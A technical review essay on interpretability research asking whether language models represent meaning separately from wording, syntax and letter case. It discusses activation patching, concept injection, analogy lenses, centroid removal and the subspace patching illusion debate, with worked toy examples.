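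Even so, a successful swap doesn't prove that the two contributions lie in separate linear subspaces. Imagine a vector with a single number. The concept heads add 2 for "book" or −2 for "lemon", and the language heads add 1 for Chinese or −1 for Italian. The four sums are all different:

| | Chinese | Italian |
|---|---|---|
| "Book" | 3 | 1 |
| "Lemon" | −1 | −3 |

If we replace the −2 in Chinese "lemon" with 2, the sum changes from −1 to 3, which is Chinese "book". The swap works even though meaning and language lie on one line. No linear readout can recover the language, because the Chinese and Italian values alternate, but an MLP layer can. This scheme would fail for thousands of concepts in one dimension, but a real model could still use a partly overlapping version of it. Swapping the outputs of whole heads would not reveal the overlap, so detecting it requires experiments that change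 chosen directions of a vector.

### Adding a concept to a line of text

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model can still repeat a sentence when an unrelated concept is added to its activations. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then added this vector at every token of an unrelated sentence. In one run Lindsey asked the model what word it was thinking about, and in another Lindsey asked it to repeat the sentence.

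The experiment used 50 pairs, each with a word and a sentence. A second model judged the answer about the word by choosing which of ten words it most resembled, so chance was 10%. Lindsey counted a pair as a success only if the second model chose the right word and the tested model repeated the sentence exactly. All nine standard Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, scored well above chance, and Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best. Each model's score comes from its best layer and injection strength. In Opus 4.1 the best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network, and only intermediate strengths worked. Lindsey regards the result as proof that the ability exists, not as a measure of how general it is, partly because the Opus models seemed to do much worse without "Answer immediately" in the prompt.

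Lindsey leaves open whether the model keeps the concept and the text apart by using different subspaces or different layers, and the experiment's design favors the layers explanation. Injecting the concept two-thirds of the way through the network leaves all the earlier layers unchanged. When the model repeats the sentence, heads in those layers can copy the tokens from vectors that never contained "bread". The sentence might also survive in later layers because adding one vector changes only one direction out of thousands. Most of the information about the tokens could therefore remain readable even if meaning and wording shared many directions. A stricter test would inject the concept in an early layer, or block heads in layers before the injection from copying the sentence.

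Another of Lindsey's examples shows how hard it can be to separate wording from meaning in a concept vector. To isolate letter case, Lindsey subtracted the activations for a control prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters, then injected the difference into Opus 4.1. The model's response described an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. Either the direction for capitals also carries some of the meaning of shouting, or the prompt in capitals activated separate directions for capitals and shouting, and the subtraction kept both. Lindsey selected this example by hand, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

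Later work examines more closely whether models can detect that someone has injected a concept at all. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, reports that they can across a variety of prompts, with a moderate success rate and no false alarms. Detection was strongest when the model answered as its trained assistant persona, and no single linear confound explained it. These results make it harder to dismiss the model's reports as a side effect of pushing it towards "yes", but they don't address whether the model reads the concept and the sentence from separate subspaces.

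### A conceptual subspace in Llama-3.1 70B

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced only the part of a vector that lies in a chosen subspace. In their main task, a reverse dictionary, the prompt gives descriptions paired with words, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", and the model should answer "moon". With 24 examples, Llama-3.1 70B got 88% right.

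To find the subspace, the researchers recorded the vector at the last position for many concepts and compared the directions in which the concepts differed most at each layer. These directions changed quickly until about layers 36 to 40 of 80, then became fairly stable. For the middle and late layers, Xu and colleagues looked for one table of coordinates, G, that fits every layer at once, by minimising

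Σ ‖G − X_ℓ W_ℓ‖²

Here each row of X_ℓ is one concept's vector at layer ℓ, W_ℓ selects and combines directions in that layer, and the sum runs over layers. A constraint on G rules out the trivial all-zero solution. If "moon" is close to "star" in the coordinates of layer 45, the method looks for directions at layer 70 that put them equally close. The relations between concepts were almost the same at all these layers, but the directions shifted gradually. The "conceptual subspace" is therefore a series of similar subspaces rather than one fixed subspace for the whole model.

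The researchers then damaged the prompt and repaired only the part of the vector inside the subspace:

patched vector = damaged vector + P (clean vector − damaged vector)

P is the projection onto the subspace. In the earlier toy model, the first two numbers represent meaning and the last two represent letter case. Suppose the clean vector is "boat", (1, 0, 1, 0), and the damaged one is "GOAT", (0, 1, 0, 1). If P keeps the first two numbers, the patched vector takes those from "boat" and the last two from "GOAT", which gives (1, 0, 0, 1), or "BOAT". The patch changes the meaning and keeps the capitals.

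In Llama-3.1 70B, such a patch reversed most of the drop in the right word's log-probability caused by the corruption. A patch at around layer 40 recovered 91% of the drop when the descriptions in the examples were corrupted, and 88% when the example answers were corrupted. When the description the model was supposed to identify was corrupted, recovery reached 98% at around layer 42 and was still 82% at layer 78. Patching random subspaces of the same size recovered much less.

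Patching individual heads showed which ones build the subspace. The heads that mattered for learning from the examples were mostly in layers 17 to 40. They wrote more strongly into the subspace than other heads did, and their outputs were better aligned with it. Those before layer 38 attended mainly to the example descriptions, the answers and the arrows between them. The heads that mattered for the new description tended to come later, and a few in layers 79 and 80 may help turn the concept into a token.

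Xu and colleagues also deleted the subspace from one layer at a time. In the worst cases, around layers 44–45 and 77–78, the log-probability of the right word fell by more than 1, which cuts its probability to less than about 37% of its former value. The model could often still get the answer, and the deletion did less damage when the prompt had more examples. This would be expected if later heads can fetch the information again from other positions, which the deletion leaves alone. Deleting everything except the subspace barely affected performance until the last few layers.

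In another test, the researchers took the difference between two concepts under one set of examples, rotated it to fit the subspace under a second set, and added it there. This moved the model from one answer towards the other almost as effectively as using the second set's subspace directly. So the relations between concepts carry over between prompts, although the subspace itself may shift.

These interventions act on directions, so they come closer to testing the subspace hypothesis than moving whole heads does. But the random subspaces are a weak control. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, their method favours directions in which the vectors vary a lot. Such directions may contain much of the difference between a clean and a damaged prompt, whatever kind of information that is, while a random subspace would contain little of it. A better control would use other directions in which the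 vectors vary as much.

The experiment also doesn't separate meaning from wording. Each concept in the reverse dictionary has one expected English word, so a subspace that distinguishes "moon" from "star" could encode their meanings, their tokens or both. The model could still name the concept from the subspace alone, so either the subspace includes the wording or later layers can derive it from the meaning. Patches lost much of their effect at layer 79, as expected if the model turns meanings into tokens there, but this evidence is indirect. A direct test would move only the conceptual subspace from a prompt whose example answers are in lowercase to one whose example answers are in capitals. If the subspace holds only meaning, moving it from a prompt for "moon" should make a model that was about to write "STAR" write "MOON" instead.

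## Can linear operations isolate meaning from form?

Patching can put the meaning from one prompt into another, but it moves the outputs of whole heads or relies on a subspace that may also contain wording. Another approach is to take a vector out of the model, apply a linear operation to it, and test what the result still represents. Feucht and colleagues did this with single words in Llama-2-7b, where form means spelling and word endings, and Acevedo and colleagues did it with sentences in DeepSeek-V3, where form means grammatical structure.

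### Building a lens from attention heads

A head's OV matrix determines what the head copies from a vector. To capture what the concept heads copy as a group, Feucht and colleagues added up the OV matrices of the 80 heads with the highest concept copying scores:

concept lens = W_OV⁽¹⁾ + W_OV⁽²⁾ + … + W_OV⁽⁸⁰⁾

The token lens is the same sum for the top 80 token heads. Ignoring normalisation, multiplying a word's vector by the concept lens gives the summed output the concept heads would produce if each attended only to that word.

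This description is exact only for heads in the same layer. The concept heads are in several layers, so in a real run they read different versions of the vector, and the model never computes this sum. Feucht and colleagues include heads from different layers because similar sums had worked in earlier research, possibly because the middle layers use similar representations.

### Athens − Greece + China

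The lenses make it possible to test whether word analogies work better in one kind of space than another. To get a vector for each place name, the researchers put it after "She travelled to", ran the model, and recorded the vector at the name's last token. They then multiplied each vector by a lens L and calculated

L(Athens) − L(Greece) + L(China)

The answer is correct if L(Beijing) is closer to the result than any other word in the task. The method got at most 47% of the capitals right with raw vectors and 80% with the concept lens, about as many as Llama-2-7b gets right when prompted with five examples.

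Because the lens is linear, one would get the same result by doing the arithmetic on the raw vectors and applying the lens afterwards. The lens therefore improves accuracy only by changing which word counts as nearest. In a talk about this work, Feucht pictured a "semantic plane" with a separate axis for a word's first letter. A toy version has two numbers for meaning and one for the letter's place in the alphabet:

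| Word | Greece (0) or China (1) | Country (0) or capital (1) | First letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Greece | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| China | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Beijing | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Athens − Greece + China is (1, 1, −3). The first two numbers match Beijing's, but the third is so far off that Athens is nearer (4.1 away, compared with 5 for Beijing). If a lens multiplies the third number of every vector by 0.1, the result becomes (1, 1, −0.3). Beijing is then 0.5 away and Athens 1.1, so the answer is correct.

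### How demanding is the analogy test?

Analogies have been unreliable evidence about geometry. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested them on word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word. When any word in the vocabulary could be the answer, the nearest one was almost always one of the input words. Across all tasks, the equivalent of answering "China" in the capitals example occurred in 93% of cases, and the equivalent of answering "Athens" in 5%.

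Most studies of word analogies exclude the input words from the possible answers, but then a method can succeed without using the analogy. Linzen found that choosing the nearest neighbour of the last input word solved 70% of the plural analogies, because "bananas" is already close to "banana". Moving in the opposite direction from the one the analogy calls for still solved 45%.

Feucht and colleagues report that wrong answers are often one of the inputs, so the inputs must have been among the possible answers, which makes the test stricter. For the result to be closer to Beijing than to China, adding the difference between Athens and Greece to China must move it more than halfway towards Beijing. If that difference is as long as the one between Beijing and China, and distance is measured in a straight line, the angle between the two differences must be below 60 degrees. *Analogies minus analogy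 test* (2020) found that the differences in ordinary word embeddings are often not similar enough for the arithmetic to work. An accuracy of 80% therefore suggests that the concept lens brings the differences much closer to parallel.

Going from a country to its capital is also harder than the reverse. In Linzen's main word2vec space, with the input words excluded as possible answers, going from capital to country worked 90% of the time, but going from country to capital worked only 53%.

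In another respect the test is easy, because the correct answer only has to rank above the other words in the task. The standard set of common capitals has 506 problems, the number that 23 word pairs produce (23 × 22). That leaves 46 possible answers instead of a whole vocabulary, so a random guess would be right about 2% of the time.

### Where each lens works and where both fail

The concept lens also did best on family words, such as son − daughter + mom = dad. The token lens did best when the answer depended on a word's ending, as in code − coding + dancing = dance. Feucht and colleagues report about 80% accuracy on such participles with the token lens and 30% with raw vectors. Relative to prompting, the arithmetic still did worse on participles than on capitals, which they find odd because participles seem simpler.

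The baseline was the sum of the OV matrices of all 1,024 heads, used to check whether any large combination of heads would help, perhaps by emphasising directions that attention uses in general. On most tasks, the better of the two specialised lenses beat this sum. The exceptions were adverbs ("quickly"), comparatives ("bigger") and superlatives ("greatest"). Perhaps these tasks require information from both lenses, since "bigger" differs from "big" in meaning as well as spelling. A sum of 80 random heads from the same layers would be a fairer baseline, because it would show whether the choice of heads matters apart from their number and depth.

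Both lenses failed on opposites such as "likely" and "unlikely". Feucht and colleagues explain that being an opposite works in both directions, so the arithmetic would require

possible − impossible = impossible − possible

This is true only if the two words have the same vector. But the test set always pairs a plain adjective with its prefixed opposite, so a constant difference for the negative prefix would be enough to succeed. The failure is therefore more informative than the explanation suggests, because it indicates that neither lens represents such prefixes in a consistent direction.

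Another failure involves relations that link many words to one. "Remember" and "rabbit" both start with R. If the difference between a word and its first letter were always the same, the two words would have to be at the same point, as they would be in a space that contained only first letters. The token lens, which is the lens for wording, identifies first letters much more accurately than raw vectors do, but it also keeps other information that separates the two words, so it captures a mixture of many properties.

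Accuracy also depended on context. Without the introductory phrase "You will have to pay in", accuracy on currencies was much lower, perhaps because a word like "real" isn't recognisable as a currency on its own. For common capitals, leaving out the phrase raised accuracy slightly.

### The rank problem

The concept lens is full rank, like the token lens, so it deletes nothing, whereas a matrix that isolates a semantic subspace should delete everything outside it. Each head in Llama-2-7b has 128 dimensions, so 80 heads have 10,240 in total, more than enough to span a 4,096-dimensional space. Inverting the lens would, in principle, recover the whole vector, including the spelling. In the toy example, multiplying the third number by 0.1 keeps the first letter from determining which word is nearest, but multiplying the result by 10 would restore the original number.

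To see whether the lenses need all these dimensions, the researchers used a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple terms:

L = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term measures the vector along a direction v, scales the result by σ, and writes it along a direction u. Keeping only the 256 terms with the largest σ makes the lens ignore 3,840 of the 4,096 dimensions, yet accuracy stayed about the same. If the cut had projected the vectors onto a purely semantic subspace, one might have expected it to remove interference and raise accuracy.

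I wouldn't read much into the lack of improvement.

 The terms that the cut removes have small values of σ, so they hardly affected the distances in the first place.

The lack of damage is weak evidence too. Reducing the lens made from all 1,024 heads to 256 dimensions also did no damage, although that lens wasn't built to select meaning. With only 46 words, even a random projection to 256 dimensions would roughly preserve the distances between them. The result shows that 256 dimensions are enough for these analogies, but not that those dimensions exclude wording.

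Even the reduced lens is not strictly a projection. A projection leaves any vector already in the subspace unchanged, whereas the lens reads along one set of directions and writes along another, so "concept subspace" could refer to either set. One could test for separation by deleting the directions that the token lens reads most strongly and checking whether the concept lens still produces Beijing, then doing the reverse. Feucht and colleagues did not report such a test, and their released code covers only Llama-2-7b.

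### Does the model do this arithmetic itself?

The analogies show what a researcher can compute from the vectors, which may differ from what the model computes. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick had earlier found that late MLP layers in GPT-2 Medium produce a vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" when added to it. Feucht and colleagues speculate that this is the same vector as Athens − Greece in concept space, and that later MLP layers have learned to work with the concept heads' output.

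Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, looked for similar arithmetic in six other models. Their prompts paired a question word with an answer, such as a country with its capital, and put a separator between them. Along each of the 30 directions in which the vectors varied most, they tried to predict the answer's vector from a weighted sum of the question word's and separator's vectors. Along the best directions, the sum explained 65 to 99% of the variation, compared with at most 2% when they shuffled the answers. In three of the four models they edited, changing the separator's vector along the best three directions changed the model's answer in at least 96% of trials.

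The models do seem to use these directions, but the directions may not represent meaning. A question word and its answer are close together in the prompt, so their vectors could be related because they share information about position. Shuffling the answers would destroy that relationship too.

### Syntax and meaning as averages

Acevedo and colleagues started from sentences instead of attention heads. They collected about 2,000 English sentences of six to ten words, covering 96 part-of-speech sequences. Each sentence had a "syntax twin" with the same sequence but an unrelated meaning, and a paraphrase with a different structure.

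A sentence's syntax centroid is the average vector of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. Its semantic centroid is the average vector of its translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. Neither average includes the sentence itself, and the semantic centroid also leaves out the English paraphrase. To remove syntax from a sentence vector X with syntax centroid S, the researchers calculated

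X without syntax = X − (X · S / |S|²) S

For example, if X is (3, 4) and S is (2, 0), then X · S is 6 and |S|² is 4. Subtracting 1.5 × (2, 0) leaves (0, 4), which is at a right angle to S. Removing meaning works the same way with the semantic centroid.

Subtracting the whole centroid would be simpler but can give misleading results. In the early layers, an English sentence has almost no component along the vector for its Spanish translation, so subtracting that vector from both the sentence and its paraphrase adds the same new component to each. The researchers found that this made the two look more similar.

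### Comparing neighbours

To measure similarity, Acevedo and colleagues compared each sentence's neighbours with those of its partner. Suppose the sentence closest to A among the originals is B. If the two sets of vectors have the same structure, then B's twin should also be close to A's twin. The researchers ranked all the twins by their distance from A's twin and noted the rank of B's twin. They did the same in the other direction and averaged the ranks over all N sentences:

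similarity = 1 − 2 × (average rank) / N

Unrelated sets score about 0, and sets with the same nearest neighbours score almost 1. With 2,000 sentences, a score of 0.7 corresponds to an average rank of 300.

Syntax twins scored above 0.7 in every layer when the researchers joined the vectors of a sentence's last tokens end to end. Averaging those vectors instead, which loses word order, lowered the scores but kept them above 0.4. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the middle ones. Averaging raised their scores, as expected when the same meaning appears in a different order.

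Removing either centroid greatly reduced the similarity it targeted. As a control, the researchers removed centroids belonging to other sentences, which generally had a smaller effect, so the reduction is not just a result of deleting an arbitrary direction. But in the middle layers, when the tokens were joined end to end, removing another sentence's syntax centroid also had a strong effect. The researchers do not explain why.

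Removing meaning had little effect on syntactic similarity, about the same as removing a random semantic centroid. But removing syntax reduced semantic similarity more than removing a random syntax centroid did. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that syntax carries some of the meaning, such as where each noun stands in relation to the verb.

### What the probes recovered

They also tested the altered vectors with two probes. For syntax, a linear classifier had to identify which of the 96 sequences a sentence had. For meaning, they ranked all the paraphrases by their cosine similarity to the sentence and checked whether the right one was in the top three. The results for DeepSeek-V3, each from its best layer, were as follows:

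| Removed from the sentence | Syntax accuracy | Paraphrase recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Its own meaning | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Its own syntax | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Another sentence's meaning | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Another sentence's syntax | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The separation looks clean, since each removal harms only the probe it targets. The pattern was the same in two smaller models, Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b, where removing syntax lowered syntax accuracy to 0.01, about chance, while removing meaning left it unchanged.

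The drop in syntax accuracy probably overstates how much syntax is gone. The classifier was trained on intact vectors and was not retrained after the removal. The choice of which direction to delete also depended on the correct answer, so a new classifier might identify the sequence from which centroid's direction is missing. Deleting the directions of all 96 syntax centroids from every sentence would avoid this problem and also test a fixed subspace.

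Meaning was harder to remove. A random guess would put the right paraphrase in the top three less than 0.2% of the time, so a recall of 0.66 shows that a lot of information remains. Some of that information may be about wording. "We must carefully observe the rules" and its paraphrase "The rules must be followed with care" share several words. A centroid made from translations probably contains little about English spelling, so removing it would leave those shared words available for finding the match.

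### Why removing syntax helped one measure and hurt the other

Removing syntax reduced semantic similarity but raised paraphrase recall from 0.85 to 0.90. Recall also rose in Qwen2-7b (from 0.91 to 0.92) and Gemma3-12b (from 0.55 to 0.64). These are single runs, and the increase in Qwen2-7b is negligible, but recall did not fall in any of the three models, although the similarity measure suggested it would.

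The increase makes sense if syntax interferes with finding a paraphrase. Let the first two numbers of a vector represent meaning and the third represent structure, with 1 for active and −1 for passive. An active sentence is (1, 0, 1), its passive paraphrase is (1, 0, −1), and an unrelated active sentence is (0, 1, 1). The first sentence has a cosine similarity of 0 with its paraphrase and 0.5 with the unrelated sentence, so a search for the closest match would pick the unrelated sentence. Removing the structure from the first sentence leaves (1, 0, 0), which has a similarity of 0.71 with the paraphrase and 0 with the unrelated sentence.

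The neighbour measure instead compares the distances among the originals with the distances among the paraphrases. Syntax was removed only from the originals, and sentences with different structures lost different directions. This can change the distances among the originals even if each one keeps its meaning.

Some of the original agreement may also have come from syntax. If sentences with the same structure tend to get paraphrases with similar structures (for example, several active sentences might all become passive), they will be neighbours in both sets regardless of their meaning. Removing syntax would then lower the score without harming meaning. This makes the asymmetry weaker evidence that meaning depends on syntax.

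### How much the centroids leave out

The squared cosine between a sentence vector and a centroid is the share of the vector's squared length that lies along that centroid. In DeepSeek-V3, the two centroids together account for at most about 40% of the squared length, with the peak in the middle layers. That is a lot for two directions among thousands, but most of the squared length remains unexplained. The rest could include wording, knowledge about the world, and aspects of syntax and meaning that averaging misses.

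After the researchers subtracted the average of all sentences, each sentence's syntax and meaning centroids were nearly orthogonal, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.1, or an angle of about 84 degrees. The syntax and meaning subspaces may still not be orthogonal, because the syntax direction of one sentence could overlap with the meaning directions of others.

Syntax and semantics also develop at different times. In Pythia-6.9b, syntax centroids accounted for up to about half of the squared length very early in training, while the share for semantic centroids grew gradually later.

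Acevedo and colleagues expect that the centroids could steer a model towards a particular structure or meaning, but they did not alter any vectors while a model was generating text. Their results therefore show what can be read from the vectors, but not how removing a centroid would change what the model writes.

### Learning the separation instead

Saha and colleagues trained a linear map to separate syntax from meaning, rather than building one from attention heads or averages. Allowing the subspaces to be non-orthogonal made no difference to the meaning score in Pythia 410M, but raised it from 0.56 to 0.80 in Pythia 160M and from 0.48 to 0.79 in GPT-2 XL, out of a maximum of 1. In these two models, meaning and syntax may be separable without being close to orthogonal.

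A flexible map might create a separation that isn't really there, so Saha and colleagues ran controls on an image model. When they shuffled the labels for content and style, the separation disappeared. They also could not separate a picture's exact content from its general category, because the content determines the category.

A word's spelling nearly determines its meaning, while a sequence of parts of speech reveals almost nothing about the topic. This makes spelling and meaning a closer parallel to content and category than syntax and meaning are. Success in separating syntax from meaning is therefore weak evidence that spelling can be separated from meaning too.

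### Two kinds of form

The studies of Llama-2-7b and DeepSeek-V3 differ in almost every respect that matters for the hypothesis:

| | Feucht and colleagues | Acevedo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Single words | Short sentences |
| Form | Spelling and word endings | Sequence of parts of speech |
| Meaning | Relations such as country and capital | What six translations share |
| Operation | The same matrix for every word | A different deletion for each sentence |
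| Main test | Can one read it out? | Can one remove it? |

Under these definitions, a noun's plurality can count as both syntax and meaning. The DeepSeek-V3 study treats singular and plural nouns as different parts of speech, so the plurality of "rules" counts as syntax. But the Spanish translation, "las reglas", is also plural, so the semantic centroid can contain that information too. In Llama-2-7b, plural nouns worked with both lenses.

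The DeepSeek-V3 study does not cover letter case. Writing "We must carefully observe the rules" in capitals changes neither its parts of speech nor its translations, so both of its centroids would stay the same.

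## When does evidence for a subspace mislead?

If a linear probe works on words outside its training data, the words' vectors contain the property in a form that one matrix can extract. But the model may make no use of it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes the hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs

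0 × first value + 2 × second value + 1 × third value = x

A probe can read x perfectly from the first value even though changing that value never changes the output. Something similar happens in real models. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study of GPT-2 XL, which found that neurons whose activity correlates strongly with a concept can have little or no effect on the model's predictions in tasks that use the concept.

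### Probes and correlated properties

A probe can also pick up the wrong property when two properties tend to occur together. Suppose that warnings are usually in capitals. Let m be 1 for a warning and −1 for any other text, and let c be 1 for capitals and −1 for lowercase. In the probe's training data, m and c match 90% of the time. The model's vector is (m + noise, c), where the noise has a variance of 1. Meaning and letter case are therefore at right angles, but the meaning is harder to read. The linear formula that predicts m with the smallest average squared error is

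0.26 × first number + 0.59 × second number

This probe for meaning relies mostly on capitals because they are the less noisy signal. Its direction is only 24 degrees from the direction for letter case, so a researcher who compared the two probes would conclude that the model hardly separates meaning from letter case. If m and c match only half the time, the formula becomes 0.5 × the first number, and the error disappears.

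The remedy is to use data in which every meaning occurs equally often in every written form. Such data is easy to build for letter case but nearly impossible to build for spelling, although including synonyms, translations and words with two meanings helps.

### Damage and repair

Deleting a subspace tests whether the model depends on it, but the result can mislead if the subspace is poorly chosen. In the example, deleting the faulty meaning probe's direction would leave 91% of the meaning signal but only 41% of the signal for capitals. The model could still recognise warnings, and a researcher might wrongly infer that it stores their meaning elsewhere.

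Later layers can also undo a change to a subspace. Guda's method splits each vector into the predicted token's direction, a leading slice, a second slice and a large remainder. Guda rotated the leading slice once, at an early layer, which turned its contents by 102 degrees on average. By the second-last layer, the contents were within 2 degrees of their original direction in all seven models that use the whole network for every token. They were still off by 1.8 to 4.7 degrees in three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. So a model may depend on a subspace even if deleting it at one layer does no harm. Repeating the deletion at every later layer guards against missing that dependence.

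Large damage to a model's predictions can also mislead, because it may reflect the size of the altered subspace or the type of change. In Guda's experiments, halving the remainder changed the models' predictions about as much as scrambling the leading slice (0.047 and 0.052 nats), though the remainder has thousands of dimensions and the slice has about four. Mixing up the remainder's directions while roughly keeping its length had about 60 times the effect of halving it. A fair control therefore makes the same kind of change to another subspace with the same number of dimensions and the same variance.

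The remainder also shows that readability is a poor guide to importance. In 27 of 30 combinations of model and prompt set, prompts from the same group were less alike in the remainder than prompts from different groups. A researcher looking for what a group's prompts had in common would have overlooked the remainder, although disturbing it did the most damage.

### The subspace patching illusion

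To patch along a single direction v of length 1, a researcher computes

patched vector = old vector + (amount of v in the source − amount of v in the old vector) × v

If changing a vector within a subspace makes the model behave as intended, that shows the change can produce the behaviour. But the model may normally produce it in another way, as Makelov and colleagues show.

Take a component whose output has two numbers. The first is 1 for a boat and −1 for a goat, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is 0 for both words, but if it were 1, the model would write "boat". (Ordinarily, the model distinguishes boats from goats through some other component.) Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. A researcher now patches from "boat", (1, 0), into "goat", (−1, 0):

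| What the patch replaces | Patched vector | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| First number | (1, 0) | None |
| Second number | (−1, 0) | None |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | None |
| Amount of the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | Model writes "boat" |

The two words differ by √2 along the diagonal, so the last patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1). The words differ only in the disconnected direction, but the patch changes both directions and so activates the dormant one. The result, (0, 1), never occurs in ordinary text. The researcher seems to have found a direction for meaning in a component that plays no part in choosing the word.

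### The indirect-object experiment

Makelov and colleagues found this effect in GPT-2 small. In one prompt, Mary and John go to the store, and the text ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model correctly continues with "Mary". According to earlier research, four heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and heads in later layers use this signal to attend to the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads, but the earlier research found that it did not contribute significantly.

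The researchers trained two directions so that patching along either would reverse the position signal, one in that MLP's neurons and the other in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on sentences with new names, objects and places. In the table, a shift of 100% means the patch removes the model's average preference for the right name.

| What the patch replaces | Shift towards the wrong name | Wrong name wins |
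|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that affects the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of it that the name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output. Most of the patch's effect depended on the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they still found a direction with an even stronger effect, which can't have come from anything the layer had learned about names.

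The residual-stream direction passed the same checks. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name-copying heads' attention from one name to the other. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream safer for patching in general, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a position passes through it, whereas information can bypass an MLP.

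### The reply

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They see the MLP direction as a fact about how networks represent information, and they argue that the test for illusions can wrongly flag a correct direction. In the small network with hidden values (x, 0, x), the third value carries the signal, so (0, 0, 1) should pass the test. The part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the full direction gives an output of 5, but patching along the shorter vector gives only 1.8.

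This result depends on leaving the vector at its shorter length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. The reply states that rescaling would strengthen its case, but this calculation shows the opposite. With rescaling, the illusory direction in this network, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also passes the test. Without it, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, while the correct direction keeps 20%. The test can't distinguish the two here because the network has a single output. It is more likely to do so in a real MLP, which has hundreds of output directions.

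Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They note that the shift measure can be large when behaviour hardly changes. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, and the wrong name has all the remaining probability, the shift is about 50%. The original paper already addresses this objection, arguing that several components contribute to the position signal, so three components with this much influence could together reverse the prediction.

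In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues patched a direction in GPT-2 XL so that the model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect again disappeared when they removed the ignored part of the direction. But they trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may just insert one particular answer.

The two groups agree about most of the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the indirect-object experiment and got 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. Atticus Geiger, an author of the reply, is also a co-author of the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The main remaining dispute is whether a direction that works only under intervention counts as part of the model's computation. It shouldn't count when the question is whether a model uses meaning and wording separately,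 because that question is about what the model does on ordinary text.

Xu and colleagues patched their conceptual subspace in the residual stream, where this problem is less likely. But a patch there can still combine two properties in amounts that never occur together, so patched vectors are worth comparing with natural ones.

### Dividing the space without labels

Probes and patches require a researcher to choose a property in advance. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the space using only the model's vectors. They observe that many features exclude one another. If the previous token is "the", it can't be "a", and if a sentence's subject is Alice, it can't be Bob. A model can pack a group of such features into one subspace with little interference. Features from different groups occur together, so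 they should lie at right angles to each other. In a toy network with two groups of 20 features and 12 dimensions, training produced this arrangement.

Their method, neighbour distance minimisation, works as follows:

1. Rotate the space and cut its coordinates into small blocks of equal size.
2. Within each block, measure the distance from every vector to its nearest neighbour.
3. Adjust the rotation to make these distances smaller, and repeat.
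4. If two blocks still carry a lot of information about each other, merge them and continue.

A four-word example shows why short distances indicate a good division. Let "BOAT" be (1, 1), "boat" (1, −1), "GOAT" (−1, 1) and "goat" (−1, −1), so that the first number is meaning and the second is letter case. In each coordinate, every word has a neighbour at distance 0. If we rotate the space by 45 degrees, each new coordinate mixes meaning with case, and the four words take the values 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Two words are now 1.41 from their nearest neighbour, so the average distance rises from 0 to 0.71.

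Huang and Hahn tested the method on five pieces of information that earlier research had located in GPT-2 small, such as the previous token and the position of the repeated name. They patched each subspace in turn and measured how unevenly the effects were distributed, from 0 if all subspaces had equal effects to nearly 1 if one subspace had almost all the effect. They consider anything above 0.6 satisfactory. Averaged over the tests, including versions that adjust for a subspace's size and variance, their method scored 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces made from clusters of sparse autoencoder features and 0.21 for random rotations. Without the adjustments, the clusters did better on two of the five tests, both in layer 8 (0.73 against 0.63 and 0.74 against 0.50). Huang and Hahn also used these tests to choose their settings, so 0.71 may be somewhat optimistic.

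One way to interpret a subspace is to find other places in a collection of texts where the vectors point in nearly the same direction within it. When this was done for one occurrence of the token "a" in GPT-2 small, four subspaces encoded the token itself, the token before it, its position in the text, and the topic (permission and licences). The topic is semantic and the tokens are textual, so this resembles the separation the hypothesis predicts.

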